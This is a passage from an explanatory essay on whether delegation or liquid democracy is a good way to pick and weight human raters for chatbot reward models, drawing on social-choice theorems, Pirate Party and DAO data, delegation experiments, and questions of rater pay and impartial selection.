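Whenever the panel includes someone from the faction, the faction is therefore the closest match for ordinary people, so they all delegate to it and it decides everything. On its 4,000 exceptions, the panel goes against two-thirds of the population. The average person disagrees with 6,150 decisions, compared with 4,750 if everyone had voted, a ratio of 1.29. A random panel of 145 people with equal votes would get almost every comparison right, because its members make exceptions on different comparisons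 and outvote one another. Each ordinary person's choice of delegate is sensible, but when they all make the same choice, the panel loses the variety that would have cancelled out individual quirks.

Meir and colleagues use an extreme version of this example, in which exceptions are very rare and the faction makes almost as many as everyone else. The ratio is then at least

3/2 − ½ × (3/4)^k

where (3/4)^k is the chance that the panel contains nobody from the faction. This equals 9/8 for a panel of one and rises towards 3/2 as the panel grows, so no weighted panel of any size can guarantee a ratio below 9/8. By the general bound, a random panel with equal votes reaches 9/8 at about 850 members. By direct calculation, 13 members are enough.

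A larger panel can do worse because it is more likely to include someone from a small faction. If the faction is 3% of the population and the panel has 145 members, the same construction gives a ratio of about 1.93, against 1.03 for equal votes. Panels with equal votes tend to make mistakes on near-ties, while a weighted panel can overrule a large majority.

### Could a better rule rescue the weights?

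People could split their votes among several members who are fairly close to them, or the developer could favour people near the centre of opinion when filling seats. Meir and colleagues prove that no such change can beat the worst-case ratio of a random panel with equal votes. Their theorem covers every rule that meets two conditions:

- The rule chooses the panel and its voting method using only a table of how often each pair of people disagree.
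- The panel decides each issue using only its members' votes on that issue.

Chains of delegation also meet the first condition if everyone names the person who agrees with them most.

The proof constructs a population in which every pair of people disagrees equally often, so the table provides no basis for seating one person instead of another or giving anyone more weight. Reversing everyone's answers leaves the table unchanged, so the rule has to treat the original and reversed populations alike. No rule does better on average across the two populations than a simple majority of random members.

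This construction needs n! issues, which is 3.6 million for ten people. No training dataset could come close to the number needed for a real population, so the theorem doesn't rule out a better method for 50,000 comparisons. The faction example is more relevant to rating because it works with 50,000 comparisons. The theorem also doesn't cover rules that use other information, such as demographic data, although Meir and colleagues expect random selection to remain the best in the worst case even with such information.

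Random selection also lets a developer draw the panel before writing any prompts. Nobody can influence the draw by misstating their views, whereas weights that depend on stated views give people a reason to do so.

### When some disagreements matter more

Meir and colleagues count every disagreement equally, but a bad answer about medicine matters more than a clumsy joke. Research on metric distortion allows for this by placing people and options in a space and measuring the distances between them. Distortion is the worst-case ratio between people's total distance to the panel's choice and their total distance to the best option.

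*Can a Few Decide for Many?* (Caragiannis, Micha and Peters, 2024) assumes that a panel chooses the option with the smallest total distance from its own members. If a fixed rule picks a small panel based on people's positions, distortion can be close to 5. In the paper's example, all the people are equally far from one another, so the rule has no way to avoid picking people who slightly prefer one of two options when everyone else strongly prefers the other. A lottery that gives everyone an equal chance of a seat keeps distortion below 3, because it doesn't pick those same people every time.

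Seating the final delegates with the most votes is a fixed rule, so it can have the higher distortion if people delegate to whoever is closest. A lottery by weight doesn't give everyone an equal chance of being seated, so the limit of 3 doesn't apply to it either. Even equal chances don't guarantee a good result, because a lottery that seats either everyone from one half of the population or everyone from the other can have distortion close to 2.

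If every possible panel is equally likely, distortion falls towards 1 as the panel grows, and the panel size needed for a given distortion rises only with the logarithm of the number of options. For a distortion of 1.1, the proof by Caragiannis and colleagues requires about 10,000 people with two options and 17,700 with a thousand, though these sizes are probably much larger than necessary.

Bad luck can still produce a disastrous panel. Ebadian and Micha's method, which draws members from circles of similar people, limits distortion to 127 for every panel of at least three members it could draw. That limit is far too high to reassure a developer, but a plain lottery's worst-case distortion grows without limit as the population grows. Caragiannis and colleagues also tested both methods on survey data from 32,561 people in the United States and 2,498 in Austria. Average distortion fell quickly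 towards 1, and the circle method did consistently better than the plain lottery. The tests used traits such as sex and education to stand in for preferences, so they show only that bad draws were rare under that assumption.

None of these results starts from statements of trust. *Evaluating Committees for Representative Democracies* (2020) comes closer, with a model in which voters elect a committee to decide issues that nobody knows in advance. Its main negative result, as Caragiannis and colleagues describe it, is that no fixed method of choosing the committee can put any limit on distortion if voters only rank candidates from a separate group. A delegation names only one person, so it carries even less information than a ranking. A developer therefore needs separate evidence that people agree with those they trust.

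Letting people choose from among themselves helps in some cases. Cembrano and Shahkarami (2025), in *Metric Distortion in Peer Selection*, study people who rank one another and whose opinions lie on a line. Choosing the people in the middle keeps the total distance between the population and the panel's members within twice the minimum. But this distance doesn't measure what the panel decides. A panel of centrists would also give a reward model the wrong proportions of opinions, because it would leave out both ends of the line.

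Rankings don't show how strongly people feel, which is part of the difficulty. According to *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation* (2025), no deterministic voting rule that uses rankings can have distortion below 3, while discussion in small groups can bring it close to 1 by drawing out more information. Rating usually discards strength of feeling too. Sana and colleagues had numerical scores for each response, but turned every difference, however small, into a comparison.

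### From votes to a reward model

The faction example looks worse for a reward model than for a vote, because a reward model learns what proportion of raters prefer each answer. On the faction's 4,000 exceptions, 32.5% of the population support the faction's answer, so the reward gap should be ln(0.325/0.675) = −0.73. But the weighted panel supports that answer almost unanimously, so the learned gap would be large and positive.

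A random panel with equal votes estimates proportions well, even over many comparisons. Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues (2025), in *The Panel Complexity of Sortition*, call a panel ε-representative on some feature if its distribution differs from the population's by at most ε. For a comparison with two answers, this means that the panel's split is within ε of the population's. They prove that the panel size needed to achieve this on many features at once grows only with the logarithm of their number. Hoeffding's inequality gives a concrete size for ℓ comparisons and a failure probability of δ:

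k ≥ ln(2ℓ/δ) / (2ε²)

A panel needs 185 people to be within 10 percentage points of the population with 95% probability on one comparison, and 726 to be that close on all 50,000 at once. A panel weighted by followers could need thousands of members for a good guarantee even on three unrelated issues.

These sizes assume that every member judges every comparison, which would take 36 million judgements. Real projects collect far fewer. In the dataset that Sana and colleagues used, a single rater judged each comparison, so there was no panel vote. If each comparison were treated separately, one random person would decide it, with a worst-case ratio of 2. A reward model avoids this by pooling what it learns from similar comparisons.

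*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) gives conditions under which pooling works. The training data are pairs of a person and an issue, each drawn at random, and training selects one set of answers from those the model can represent. The number of pairs needed grows with the model's complexity and with 1/ε², where ε is the error allowed. If the model treated every issue separately, the number of pairs would grow roughly in proportion to the number of issues. For a network with billions of parameters, the bound is too loose to give a useful sample size, but it explains how one judgement per comparison can be enough.

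Qiu's result depends on drawing the pairs independently, but a rating project takes hundreds of judgements from each rater. The data used by Sana and colleagues are even less independent, because they made a comparison from every pair of differently scored responses. One rater's scores for four responses to a prompt could yield six comparisons.

Suppose that lasting differences between raters account for 5% of the variation in judgements on some topic (an invented figure). If 145 equally weighted raters judge 345 comparisons each, their 50,000 judgements are about as precise as one judgement each from 2,750 separate people. If delegation instead gives one final delegate 40% of the weight, the effective number of raters is at most 6.25, and the panel can't be more precise than 6.25/0.05 = 125 separate people, however many comparisons it judges.

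In practice, the votes would also go to different people than in the model. In the faction example, ordinary people disagree with the faction on 16.4% of comparisons and with one another on 18%, a difference nobody would notice in daily life. A developer could measure agreement by having everyone answer 100 sample comparisons, but each estimate would have a standard error of about 4 points, too large to identify the faction reliably. The developer could also train on those answers, which would reduce the need for delegates.

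So people probably wouldn't all delegate to a faction because its members were slightly closer to them. They might delegate to a well-known nurse instead. Her exceptions would then decide the outcome just as the faction's did, even if she was no one's closest match. Outcome agreement falls because weight is concentrated, and closeness is only one possible cause of that concentration.

The worst cases may also be rare. Meir and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research on proxy voting usually found that well-chosen weights improve decisions. They cite a model by Pivato and Soh in which a weighted panel always agrees with the majority of a large electorate, even if the panel has only one member. The result depends on strong assumptions about how well delegates' preferences match those of the electorate. Real populations probably fall somewhere between that model and the faction example,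 and finding out where would require data on whom raters trust and how they judge.

### Delegating by topic

A supporter of liquid democracy could reply that people can name a different delegate for each topic. Each set of weights would then apply to fewer issues, and delegation works best with few issues.

Letting participants choose a delegate for each topic helps less than it seems to. If a developer divided 50,000 comparisons into 100 topics, each topic would still contain 500 on average, and participants would have to choose 100 delegates. A topic with many unrelated comparisons has the same problem as the full set, since a faction can be everyone's closest match within it. Meir and colleagues say that their theorem even covers a proposal by Abramowitz and Mattei that lets people readjust the panel's weights for each issue. Someone could avoid the problem by looking at a comparison,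 deciding which response they prefer, and delegating to a rater who agrees, but they would already have done the rater's job.

The reply is much stronger if people's disagreements within a topic mostly come from one underlying difference. Suppose people disagree about medical answers only because some want more warnings and others want more reassurance. Hundreds of comparisons would then behave like a single issue, and a small weighted panel would reproduce the population's split almost perfectly. The strength of the reply therefore depends on how many separate disagreements a topic contains. A developer could estimate this by having a few hundred people judge the same comparisons and checking how well one or two underlying differences predict their answers.

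Topics may not be so simple. When Ali and colleagues asked people to rate toxicity, members of the same demographic group often disagreed. This is only weak evidence, because careless rating or a division that cuts across demographic groups could also explain the disagreement.

Where a topic does depend on one question, the developer could ask the panel that question directly. For example, final delegates could vote, with their followers' weights, on how readily a chatbot should tell people to see a doctor. A random panel whose members have equal weight could then judge the thousands of individual responses.

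## Large networks: how few people hold the weight, and whether they judge better

In the faction example, people had a reason to choose the same delegates. In a large network, a few people can collect most of the votes even if everyone picks a delegate at random, because the more votes someone holds, the more likely they are to receive the next one.

### How weight grows when people name one delegate

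Gölz, Kahng and colleagues (2018), in *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy*, model a network that people join one at a time. The first person judges. Each newcomer delegates with probability d and otherwise judges. In the simplest version, a newcomer who delegates picks one earlier member at random, regardless of popularity.

Suppose that the network has 1,000 members and that 300 of their votes end with Leila. A newcomer who delegates has a 30% chance of naming someone in that group, and Leila then gets the vote, even if the newcomer has never heard of her. When the network grows from t people to t + 1, the first person's expected weight therefore grows by a factor of 1 + d/t. In a network of t people it is

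E(w₁) = Γ(t + d) / (Γ(1 + d) × Γ(t)) ≈ t^d / Γ(1 + d)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Γ(1 + d) is always between 0.88 and 1, so the weight grows roughly as t^d. The largest weight in the network is, on average, at least this big.

| People in the network | First person's share, d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 | d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.1% | 41% | 92% |
| 1 million | 0.11% | 26% | 87% |
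| 1 billion | 0.004% | 13% | 82% |

The share falls as the network grows, but very slowly if most people delegate. At d = 0.9, it wouldn't fall to 1% until the network had about 10²⁰ people. In a rating scheme, d would probably be higher than 0.9, because few people would agree to judge hundreds of comparisons. Even a 26% share limits the effective number of raters to 15, however many others judge.

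The model assumes that people delegate only to those who joined before them, so delegations can't form loops. Gölz and colleagues think this is plausible for most delegations, because newcomers tend to trust experienced members. The order could also represent competence, with each person delegating only to better judges.

### Naming two delegates

Gölz and colleagues suggest letting people name two delegates whom they trust equally. The software follows both chains of delegation and gives the vote to whichever final delegate has less weight so far. Ranked backups don't spread the weight this way, because the software uses them only when a first choice fails.

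With two random names per person, the largest weight is almost certainly close to

log₂(ln t) + a constant

The first term is 3.2 for ten thousand people and 4.4 for a billion, so the largest weight hardly grows. Suppose that final delegates with at least five votes hold 10% of all votes. A newcomer's vote must go to one of them only if both of the names the newcomer gives lead to that group, which has a probability of 10% × 10% = 1%. Each higher weight requires a similar coincidence, so the probability shrinks extremely fast. Computer scientists use the same method to spread jobs over servers, and call it the power of two choices.

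The constant depends on d and can be large. If 90% of people delegate, final delegates hold ten votes each on average, so the largest weight can't be below ten. If a million people share 145 raters, the average is about 6,900. Naming a second possible delegate can spread the votes more evenly among the raters, but it can't increase the number of raters.

In simulations with 5,000 people, letting people name a second delegate brought most of the benefit, and a third or fourth added little. Much of the benefit remained when only some people named two. The software has to choose the delegate whose chain carries less weight, because choosing at random works no better than having a single delegate. Finding the best assignment for everyone at once is NP-hard, but a simple rule that assigns people one by one came close to the optimum in the simulations.

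The software would then partly decide who gets power, and participants might suspect that it is biased towards certain outcomes. Gölz and colleagues propose settling all delegations before anyone votes. A developer could similarly publish the raters' weights before anyone sees the first comparison.

The benefit also depends on people naming different delegates. In a fuller version of the model, the chance of naming someone is proportional to (1 + the number of people who have already named them)^γ. Two names still help a lot at γ = 1. At γ = 2, one person receives nearly all the votes whether people name one delegate or two, because 99% of those who delegate name the same person twice. Gölz and colleagues call this concentration wildly unrealistic. It is less unrealistic if people have to choose among raters they don't know, since they may name the few who are famous.

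### Who knows a suitable rater?

Members of a political party can watch each other argue at meetings, but chatbot users have no similar way to find good raters among millions of other users. Suppose, using invented figures, that one person in a thousand is willing and able to be a rater, and that a typical participant knows 200 people well enough to trust their judgement. If willing raters are scattered at random, only 18% of participants know one personally, and fewer than 2% know two. Letting participants name two delegates would then be of little use to those who want to choose a rater they know.

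Onward delegation is supposed to solve this problem. If each of those 200 acquaintances knows another 200 people, a participant is within two steps of up to 40,000 people, about 40 of them willing raters. Overlapping friendships would reduce the number, but most people could probably reach a rater through someone they know. That person has to know who is willing and judge them well, which is harder than being trustworthy. People who don't want to rely on an intermediary will vote directly for a name they recognise, so their votes will go to the best-known candidates.

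### Concentration in practice

Germany's Pirate Party adopted the LiquidFeedback platform in 2010. In *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy*, Kling, Kunegis and colleagues (2015) analysed the platform's records from August 2010 to November 2013. The records cover 13,836 users, 14,964 delegations and 499,009 votes on 6,517 proposals. Most voters had no delegations, and only 38 ever had more than 100. The news magazine *Der Spiegel* wrote that one member's "vote was like a decree", although he held no office in the party. Members began to question whether the system was democratic, and many stopped using it.

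The number of delegations each member received became more unequal over the period. Members became less likely to delegate to each other on different topics, and a delegate's contacts became less likely to be linked to one another. Kling and colleagues describe a network that was slowly changing from links among friends to links between ordinary voters and a few powerful ones. We would expect this change if people increasingly chose delegates by reputation.

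The powerful delegates changed fewer results than their voting weight allowed. They were more active than other members, and they sided with the majority more often as they gained delegations. When they could have reversed a result, they did so only about a third of the time. Kling and colleagues suggest that public voting and the threat of losing delegations restrained them. Without the delegated votes, 84.9% of results would have been the same.

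This figure is less reassuring for a rating project than it seems. Removing the delegated votes leaves only the members who voted directly, so the comparison doesn't show what the whole membership would have decided. It also counts only reversed results, whereas a reward model would learn any change in the vote share. Suppose direct voters back a proposal 75 to 25 and delegated votes raise this to 85 to 15. The proposal passes either way, but the corresponding reward gap rises from 1.10 to 1.73.

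The same records contain rare evidence on whether people agree with those they trust. Kling and colleagues found that when members and their future delegates had both voted on a proposal, they had voted the same way 61% of the time, compared with 51% for two random voters. Members apparently chose delegates mainly for reasons other than shared opinions, or didn't know how their delegates had voted. A developer who wants outcome agreement therefore can't assume that raters will choose delegates who vote as they would.

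More recent data come from decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which manage shared funds or software through votes recorded on a blockchain. Members hold tokens that carry votes, and many DAOs let them delegate those votes. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) examined the delegations in 52 DAOs on 5 October 2026.

| Measure of delegated voting power | Median DAO |
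|---|---|
| Share of the largest delegate | 41.6% |
| Share of the five largest | 88.7% |
| Share of the ten largest | 97.8% |
| Delegates needed for a majority | 2 |
| Sum of the squared shares | 0.252 |

The last figure is a standard index of concentration, and its inverse is the effective number of raters. The median DAO therefore had the equivalent of about four equally weighted delegates (1/0.252). The range was from one in the most concentrated DAO to about 42 in the most dispersed.

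Voting power doesn't seem to become less concentrated as networks grow. DAOs whose tokens had a higher total value also had more delegates and token holders, but their voting power was not detectably more dispersed. The comparison covered only 28 DAOs, too few to reveal a moderate relationship.

DAOs are an imperfect guide to a system with one vote per person. Voting power in a DAO depends on how many tokens someone holds, so one rich holder can make a delegate powerful, or become a powerful delegate without persuading anyone. The records also list blockchain accounts instead of people, and if one person controls several accounts, power is more concentrated than it appears. Giving each participant one vote would remove the effect of wealth but not of fame, and weights were still very unequal in the Pirate Party, where every member had one vote.

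### What caps and split votes cost

A developer could cap the weight one person can hold. With a cap of 0.69%, the limit that suits a panel of 145, the ten largest delegates could together keep at most 6.9% of the votes. If the trust network were as concentrated as the median DAO, about 91% of all votes would have to go elsewhere.

If the software discards votes above the cap, people lose their say because they chose someone popular. If it accepts delegations until a person reaches the cap, later participants can't choose that person. Letting people name backups works better, but most of the votes would then go to second or later choices, and people who know only one suitable rater have no backup to name. The cap would therefore make the panel more equal mainly by overriding people's choices, which weakens the claim that participants authorised the panel.

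People can also get around a cap. LiquidFeedback's developers argue that members who can't delegate to someone will copy that person's ballot instead, which leaves the person with the same power but makes it harder to see. Most participants in a rating scheme couldn't do this, because they wouldn't be rating anything themselves. But a popular rater who had reached the cap could ask any further followers to delegate to a few friends, who would copy the popular rater's judgements.

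Splitting votes between delegates avoids some of this, because people can support a popular rater and a less popular one at the same time. But it helps little more than having each person name two delegates and letting the software give the whole vote to one of them. In simulations by Gölz and colleagues, the largest weight was almost identical under both methods. They therefore prefer whole votes, which leave each participant with one representative to hold responsible.

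A moderate cap may still be worthwhile as a safeguard. A 5% cap would affect only the few most powerful delegates, and it would guarantee an effective number of at least 20 if all the displaced votes were reassigned. But in a network like the median DAO, it would cut the five largest delegates' combined share from 88.7% to at most 25%, displacing more than 60% of all votes.

### When better judges make worse decisions

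Concentrating most of the weight in a few people might be acceptable if they judged better than everyone else. Their judgment is easiest to test on questions that have a right answer.

Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2021), in *Liquid Democracy: An Algorithmic Perspective*, consider a choice between a correct and an incorrect option. Each person has a fixed chance of being right, independently of the others. People know only their neighbours in a social network, and they delegate only to neighbours whose chance of being right exceeds their own by at least a set margin. This assumption about delegation favours liquid democracy, because real people sometimes choose their delegates badly.

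Delegation can still make the group less accurate. In one example, everyone knows the same person, who is right 80% of the time, while all the others are right two-thirds of the time. If everyone votes, their mistakes tend to cancel out, and a group of 101 picks the correct option more than 99.9% of the time. If everyone delegates to the best judge, the group is right only 80% of the time, because its decision depends on one opinion instead of 101 independent ones.

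The main theorem compares delegation with a vote by everyone under two requirements:

- **Positive gain:** in some large groups, delegation improves the chance of a correct decision by at least a fixed amount.
- **Do no harm:** in every large enough group, any loss from delegation is negligible.

Under a local rule, people decide whether and to whom to delegate using only what they know about their own neighbours. Kahng and colleagues show that any local rule that sometimes helps will do serious harm in some other network, by giving a few people too many votes.

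A central rule can meet both requirements under mild assumptions if it caps the number of delegations each person receives. According to *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues, 2025), the cap must grow more slowly than the square root of the logarithm of the population, which is only 3.7 for a million people. A panel of 145 raters with thousands of votes each far exceeds such a cap.

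### When delegation does help

Berinsky and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion by asking what usually happens instead of what could happen in the worst network. In their model, nature draws each person's accuracy at random, and anyone can delegate to anyone. They prove that delegation almost certainly does no harm in a large population if two things hold:

- The largest weight grows more slowly than the population, so that even the most powerful delegate's share eventually becomes negligible.
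- Delegation raises the expected number of correct votes, counted by weight, by at least a fixed fraction of the population.

A large positive gain also requires cases where the average person is wrong more often than not, but delegation raises the weighted average chance of being right above one-half. In those cases, a vote by delegates would almost certainly succeed where a vote by everyone would almost certainly fail.

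Several kinds of behaviour meet these conditions. In one, less accurate people are more likely to delegate, but they choose their delegates at random. Those who don't delegate are better judges than average, so accuracy improves even though nobody can recognise a good judge. In another, everyone is equally likely to delegate, and more accurate people are somewhat more likely to receive delegations. In both cases the largest weight grows only with the logarithm of the population.

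The two papers don't contradict each other, because they make different assumptions. Kahng and colleagues allow any network, including one in which everybody knows the same person. In the model by Berinsky and colleagues, a person's chance of being chosen depends only on their accuracy, not on how many people know them. It also changes smoothly with accuracy, so someone who is right 80% of the time can't attract far more delegations than someone who is right 79% of the time.

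This makes the favourable result hard to apply to a network of millions. Fame can give one of two equally good raters a thousand times as many followers as the other. The result also concerns populations that grow without limit, and a very large population can still be far from the limiting case. In one behaviour that Berinsky and colleagues study, people delegate at random to anyone more accurate than themselves. Weight then grows as it does in the single-name model by Gölz and colleagues. This behaviour meets the first condition, but if 90% of people delegate, the best judge in a population of a million holds 26% of the votes on average.

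### Experiments on delegation

Berinsky and colleagues also ran six experiments with 168 people, in groups of 14 to 50 whose members already knew one another. Each task had eight questions on a topic, such as matching famous buildings to countries. Participants saw the topic and, before seeing the questions, chose either to answer for themselves or to name someone in the group to answer for them. Later they also answered the questions they had delegated, so the researchers could compare delegation with a vote by everyone on the same questions.

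Less accurate participants delegated more often, and more accurate ones received more delegations. No one collected enough votes to violate the theorems' conditions, and the researchers conclude that liquid democracy was more likely overall to find the truth. However, Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* that the improvement in the share of correct answers was not statistically significant.

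The set-up usefully resembles rating in that people delegated a topic before seeing any of the questions. They could identify better judges, which is encouraging. But they chose among at most 49 acquaintances, whereas chatbot users would choose among millions of people, nearly all strangers.

Mooers and colleagues tested whether people delegate the right amount. In their first experiment, 300 participants, mostly students, guessed which of two boxes contained a prize. Each received a hint and knew how likely it was to be correct, which was 70% for experts and between 50% and 70% for everyone else. Non-experts could vote or delegate, and the software assigned each delegated vote to an expert at random. In other sessions, non-experts could vote or abstain.

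Theory predicts that a little delegation helps but a lot hurts. The table compares a vote by everyone with the best pattern of delegation in which all non-experts follow the same rule.

| Group | Share of non-experts who should delegate | Chance of a correct decision with that much delegation | If everyone votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people, 1 expert | 21.5% | 73.1% | 71.7% |
| 15 people, 3 experts | 16.2% | 84.3% | 83.2% |

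In the smaller group, only people whose hints are less than 54.3% reliable should delegate. Someone with a hint that is 60% reliable should vote, even though the expert's hint is better, because the group benefits from another independent opinion. If all four non-experts delegate, the group is right only 70% of the time.

Participants delegated 2 to 3.5 times as often as the theory recommends. Even those whose hints were at least 65% reliable delegated 37% of the time in groups of five and 27% in groups of fifteen. Abstention was close to the recommended level of about 40%.

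Delegation and a vote by everyone usually produced the same decision, so the differences in accuracy were small and not statistically significant. To get a clearer comparison, Mooers and colleagues resampled the participants to simulate the experiment 100,000 times and compared methods only on decisions where they disagreed. A vote by everyone was right more often than delegation in 70% of the simulations for groups of five and 67% for groups of fifteen. It was right more often than abstention in only 44% for groups of five and 31% for groups of fifteen.

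The second experiment removed the exact probabilities, which might have drawn participants' attention to the gap between themselves and the expert. For one second, 550 online participants watched 300 moving dots, of which 3% or 5% moved together to the left or right, and guessed the direction. Some could then vote or delegate to one of the experts, who were the 20% of the group with the best recent scores, while others could vote or abstain.

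Delegation was again much more common than abstention. In the simulations, a vote by everyone beat delegation 87% of the time for groups of five, 97% for groups of fifteen and 95% for a group of 125. Participants also overestimated the experts. On the easier version of the task, they guessed that the experts had scored 71%, but the experts were right 63% of the time and other participants 58%.

Mooers and colleagues suspect that people compare themselves with the expert and forget that others are delegating too. If so, the mistake should be at least as common in a large network, where participants can't see how many votes a delegate already holds unless the platform tells them. Publishing weights might not be enough, because participants in the first experiment learned after each round how many others had delegated and hardly adjusted.

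The two sets of experiments measure different skills. Berinsky and colleagues found that people can pick good judges among their acquaintances, while Mooers and colleagues supplied the experts and found that people rely on them too much. A developer could use people's ability to pick good judges and limit the harm from over-reliance by letting delegations decide who joins the panel but giving every member the same weight. This would be closer to the sessions with abstention, in which everyone who voted had one vote. It would also reduce participants' influence, since a delegate with a thousand followers would count no more than one with ten.

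### Why rating differs from a single vote

These theorems and experiments compare delegates with a vote by everyone, which no developer could afford for 50,000 comparisons. They also concern one decision at a time, whereas reward models learn from many similar comparisons, so it matters whether raters make random mistakes or repeat the same one.

In the earlier group, the best judge is right 80% of the time and the other members are right two-thirds of the time. If all their errors are slips, such as misreading a response, the errors average out over many comparisons, even when one person does all the rating. A reward model trained on the best judge's ratings would learn a reward gap of ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 in favour of correct responses, compared with 0.69 for a model trained on the others' ratings. Delegating to the best judge would therefore help, because the model would prefer correct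 responses more strongly.

Now suppose the errors are false beliefs. The best judge knows four facts in five and is always wrong about the fifth. Each of the others knows two facts in three, but they are wrong about different ones. A model trained on the whole group's ratings would still learn the correct answer to nearly every question, because about two-thirds of the ratings on each would be right. A model trained only on the best judge's ratings would learn the wrong answer to one question in five, and more ratings from that judge would reinforce the errors.

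Factual errors are often of the second kind. A nurse who remembers an outdated dose will consistently prefer responses that give that dose. Concentrating weight on well-informed raters is therefore safer when a task mainly needs careful attention than when it depends on what one person knows.

### Which ratings have a right answer

Some comparisons depend on facts a developer can check, such as whether a program runs, a sum is correct, a quotation appears in its source or a dose matches current guidelines. For these, a test is a better way to choose raters than delegation, because it can reveal false beliefs that a rater's friends share and therefore can't detect. Delegation is most useful where a right answer exists but is hard to check, such as whether an explanation of a rare disease is sound, and where colleagues know whose judgement has proved reliable.

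The theorems about accuracy don't apply to matters of value, such as how blunt a chatbot should be or how offensive a joke is, because no rater is more likely to be correct. A well-informed delegate may understand the arguments better but still weigh them differently from the people they represent. The modest agreement between delegates and followers in the Pirate Party is more relevant here than any of the experiments whose questions had right answers.

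Mooers and colleagues briefly consider voters who want different outcomes. In their example with three voters, one of them an expert, delegation and abstention are equally good on average. Delegation helps voters who share the expert's aims, but the others do better under abstention because it leaves them some influence over the result.

Many comparisons involve both facts and values. Whether a chatbot should tell a tired user to see a doctor at once depends on how often tiredness signals a serious illness, which is a medical fact, and on how much needless worry is acceptable to catch a rare case, which is a value judgement. A single preference between two responses combines both, so a person who delegates to a doctor for medical knowledge also hands over the value judgement. The developer could ask about them separately, with tested experts judging whether each response is medically accurate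 and a broader panel judging how cautious a chatbot should be.

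## Paid raters: when a delegation is worth money

A rater who spends four minutes on each comparison needs 23 hours to judge 345 pairs of responses, and few people would do that without pay. Once the developer pays raters, a delegation can bring its recipient money as well as responsibility, so raters have a reason to buy delegations.

People may seek delegations for income or for influence over what the reward model learns. A developer can weaken the income motive by changing how it pays raters. The influence motive exists even if nobody is paid, and it extends to outsiders who don't want to rate anything.

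### What one delegation earns

Suppose the raters hold the votes of 10,000 people, including their own, and the developer has $100,000 for 50,000 comparisons. If all raters do the same amount of work and are paid in proportion to the votes they hold, each delegation earns its holder $10. A rater could offer people $5 for their delegations and keep the rest. Someone who has never thought about who should rate chatbots loses little by accepting. If several raters compete, the price will rise towards $10, and people will choose the rater who pays them the most.

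Paying raters by weight also affects who chooses to rate. In the ten-person network, D holds four votes and passes them to E. At $10 a vote, D gives up $40 by delegating, and someone holding 500 votes would give up $5,000. Some people in this position would keep their votes and rate, even though they know a better judge. That would spread the weight over more raters, which a very concentrated network might need, but it would do so by rewarding people for ignoring their own opinion of who judges best.

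The developer could instead pay each of 145 raters the same $690. If the seats go to the candidates with the most votes, an extra delegation usually earns nothing, but one that wins the candidate a seat earns the full $690. A candidate who has 38 votes and needs 41 for a seat could pay far more than $10 for each of the three missing votes and still profit.

A lottery by weight removes the threshold, but it makes each delegation worth $10 to the candidate again. With 145 seats and 10,000 votes, each delegation adds 1.45 percentage points to a candidate's chance of a seat worth $690, and 1.45% of $690 is about $10. At 69 votes the candidate is certain of a seat, so further delegations add nothing.

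These figures don't include the value of the rater's time. If a rater could earn $20 an hour elsewhere, the 23 hours cost them $460, and the seat leaves them only $230 better off.

| How the developer pays and fills seats | Pay from one more delegation | Gain after the cost of time |
|---|---|---|
| Pay by weight, equal work | $10 | $10 |
| Pay and work both by weight | $10 | $3.33 |
| Equal pay, seats for the heaviest 145 | nothing, or $690 at the threshold | nothing, or $230 |
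| Equal pay, lottery by weight | $10 on average, up to 69 votes | $3.33 |
| Equal pay, 145 raters drawn by lot before anyone delegates | nothing | nothing |

Equal pay therefore removes the income motive completely only if the developer fills the seats before people delegate. None of these rules affects the influence motive. As long as the training loss uses delegated weights, 1,000 delegations give a rater a tenth of the total weight, whatever the rater earns.

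Raters can also pay for publicity, which is harder to object to than buying delegations directly. In *Fairness in Token Delegation*, Messias and Ide (2025) studied forum discussions in 14 DAOs and found that delegations often didn't match token holders' stated priorities. They also argue that delegation websites concentrate power further when they rank delegates by voting power. If a delegation is worth $10, a place at the top of such a list is also worth a lot of money.

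### Choosing a panel when the candidates also vote

A person who wants a paid seat has a reason not to delegate to a rival. Suppose the ten-person network has one seat, which goes to whoever has the most votes. If D delegates to E, E wins with seven votes, but if D keeps the votes, D wins four to three. D can therefore gain the seat by hiding a belief that E is the better judge.

A selection rule is impartial if nobody can change their own chance of a seat by changing whom they nominate. Researchers first studied the simpler case in which only direct nominations count. In *Sum of Us*, Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009) assume that people care only about their own selection, and look for impartial rules that choose people with many nominations. They prove that without randomness, no impartial rule can guarantee any fixed fraction of the largest possible total of nominations, however many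 seats there are.

A case with three people and two seats shows why. Ravi and Lena may each name Zoe or nobody, so there are four possible situations. When nobody names anyone, the rule must leave somebody out, and we can suppose it is Zoe. In the other three situations, she is the only person with a nomination, so a reasonable rule must seat her. Ravi's own nomination can't affect whether he gets a seat, so the situations in which he gets one come in pairs that differ only in his nomination. The same goes for Lena. The total number of seats filled is then three plus two even numbers, which is odd and so can't equal the eight seats that the four situations require.

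Alon and colleagues avoid this problem with a random partition:

1. Assign everyone at random to one of m groups.
2. Ignore every nomination between members of the same group.
3. Divide the seats evenly among the groups, using a lottery for any left over.
4. In each group, seat the people with the most nominations from the other groups.

A person's nomination can affect only who wins in other groups, so naming a rival doesn't hurt their own chances. With two groups, the panel has on average at least a quarter of the nominations that the most popular panel would have. Half of the nominations for popular people come from inside their own group and don't count, and the draw may put most of those people in one group, which has only half the seats. For k seats, Alon and colleagues use about k^(1/3) groups, and the loss shrinks towards zero as k grows. A panel of 145 would need six groups with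 24 or 25 seats each. Only a sixth of nominations would then go uncounted, which should rarely matter except to candidates near the threshold.

Holzman and Moulin (2013), in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, award a single prize using fixed districts instead of random ones, and each person makes one nomination. Anyone nominated by an absolute majority of their own district becomes a local winner. The prize goes to the local winner with the most nominations from people who are not local winners. If there are no local winners, it goes to a default person chosen in advance. In a trust network of thousands, hardly anybody would be nominated by a majority of their district, so the default person would usually win.

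Holzman and Moulin also prove that no impartial rule of this kind can guarantee both that the winner has at least one nomination and that a person nominated by everyone else wins. Fischer and Klimm (2013) note in *Optimal Impartial Selection* that such a rule must therefore sometimes pick someone nobody nominated, or pick someone with one nomination over a person everyone else nominated.

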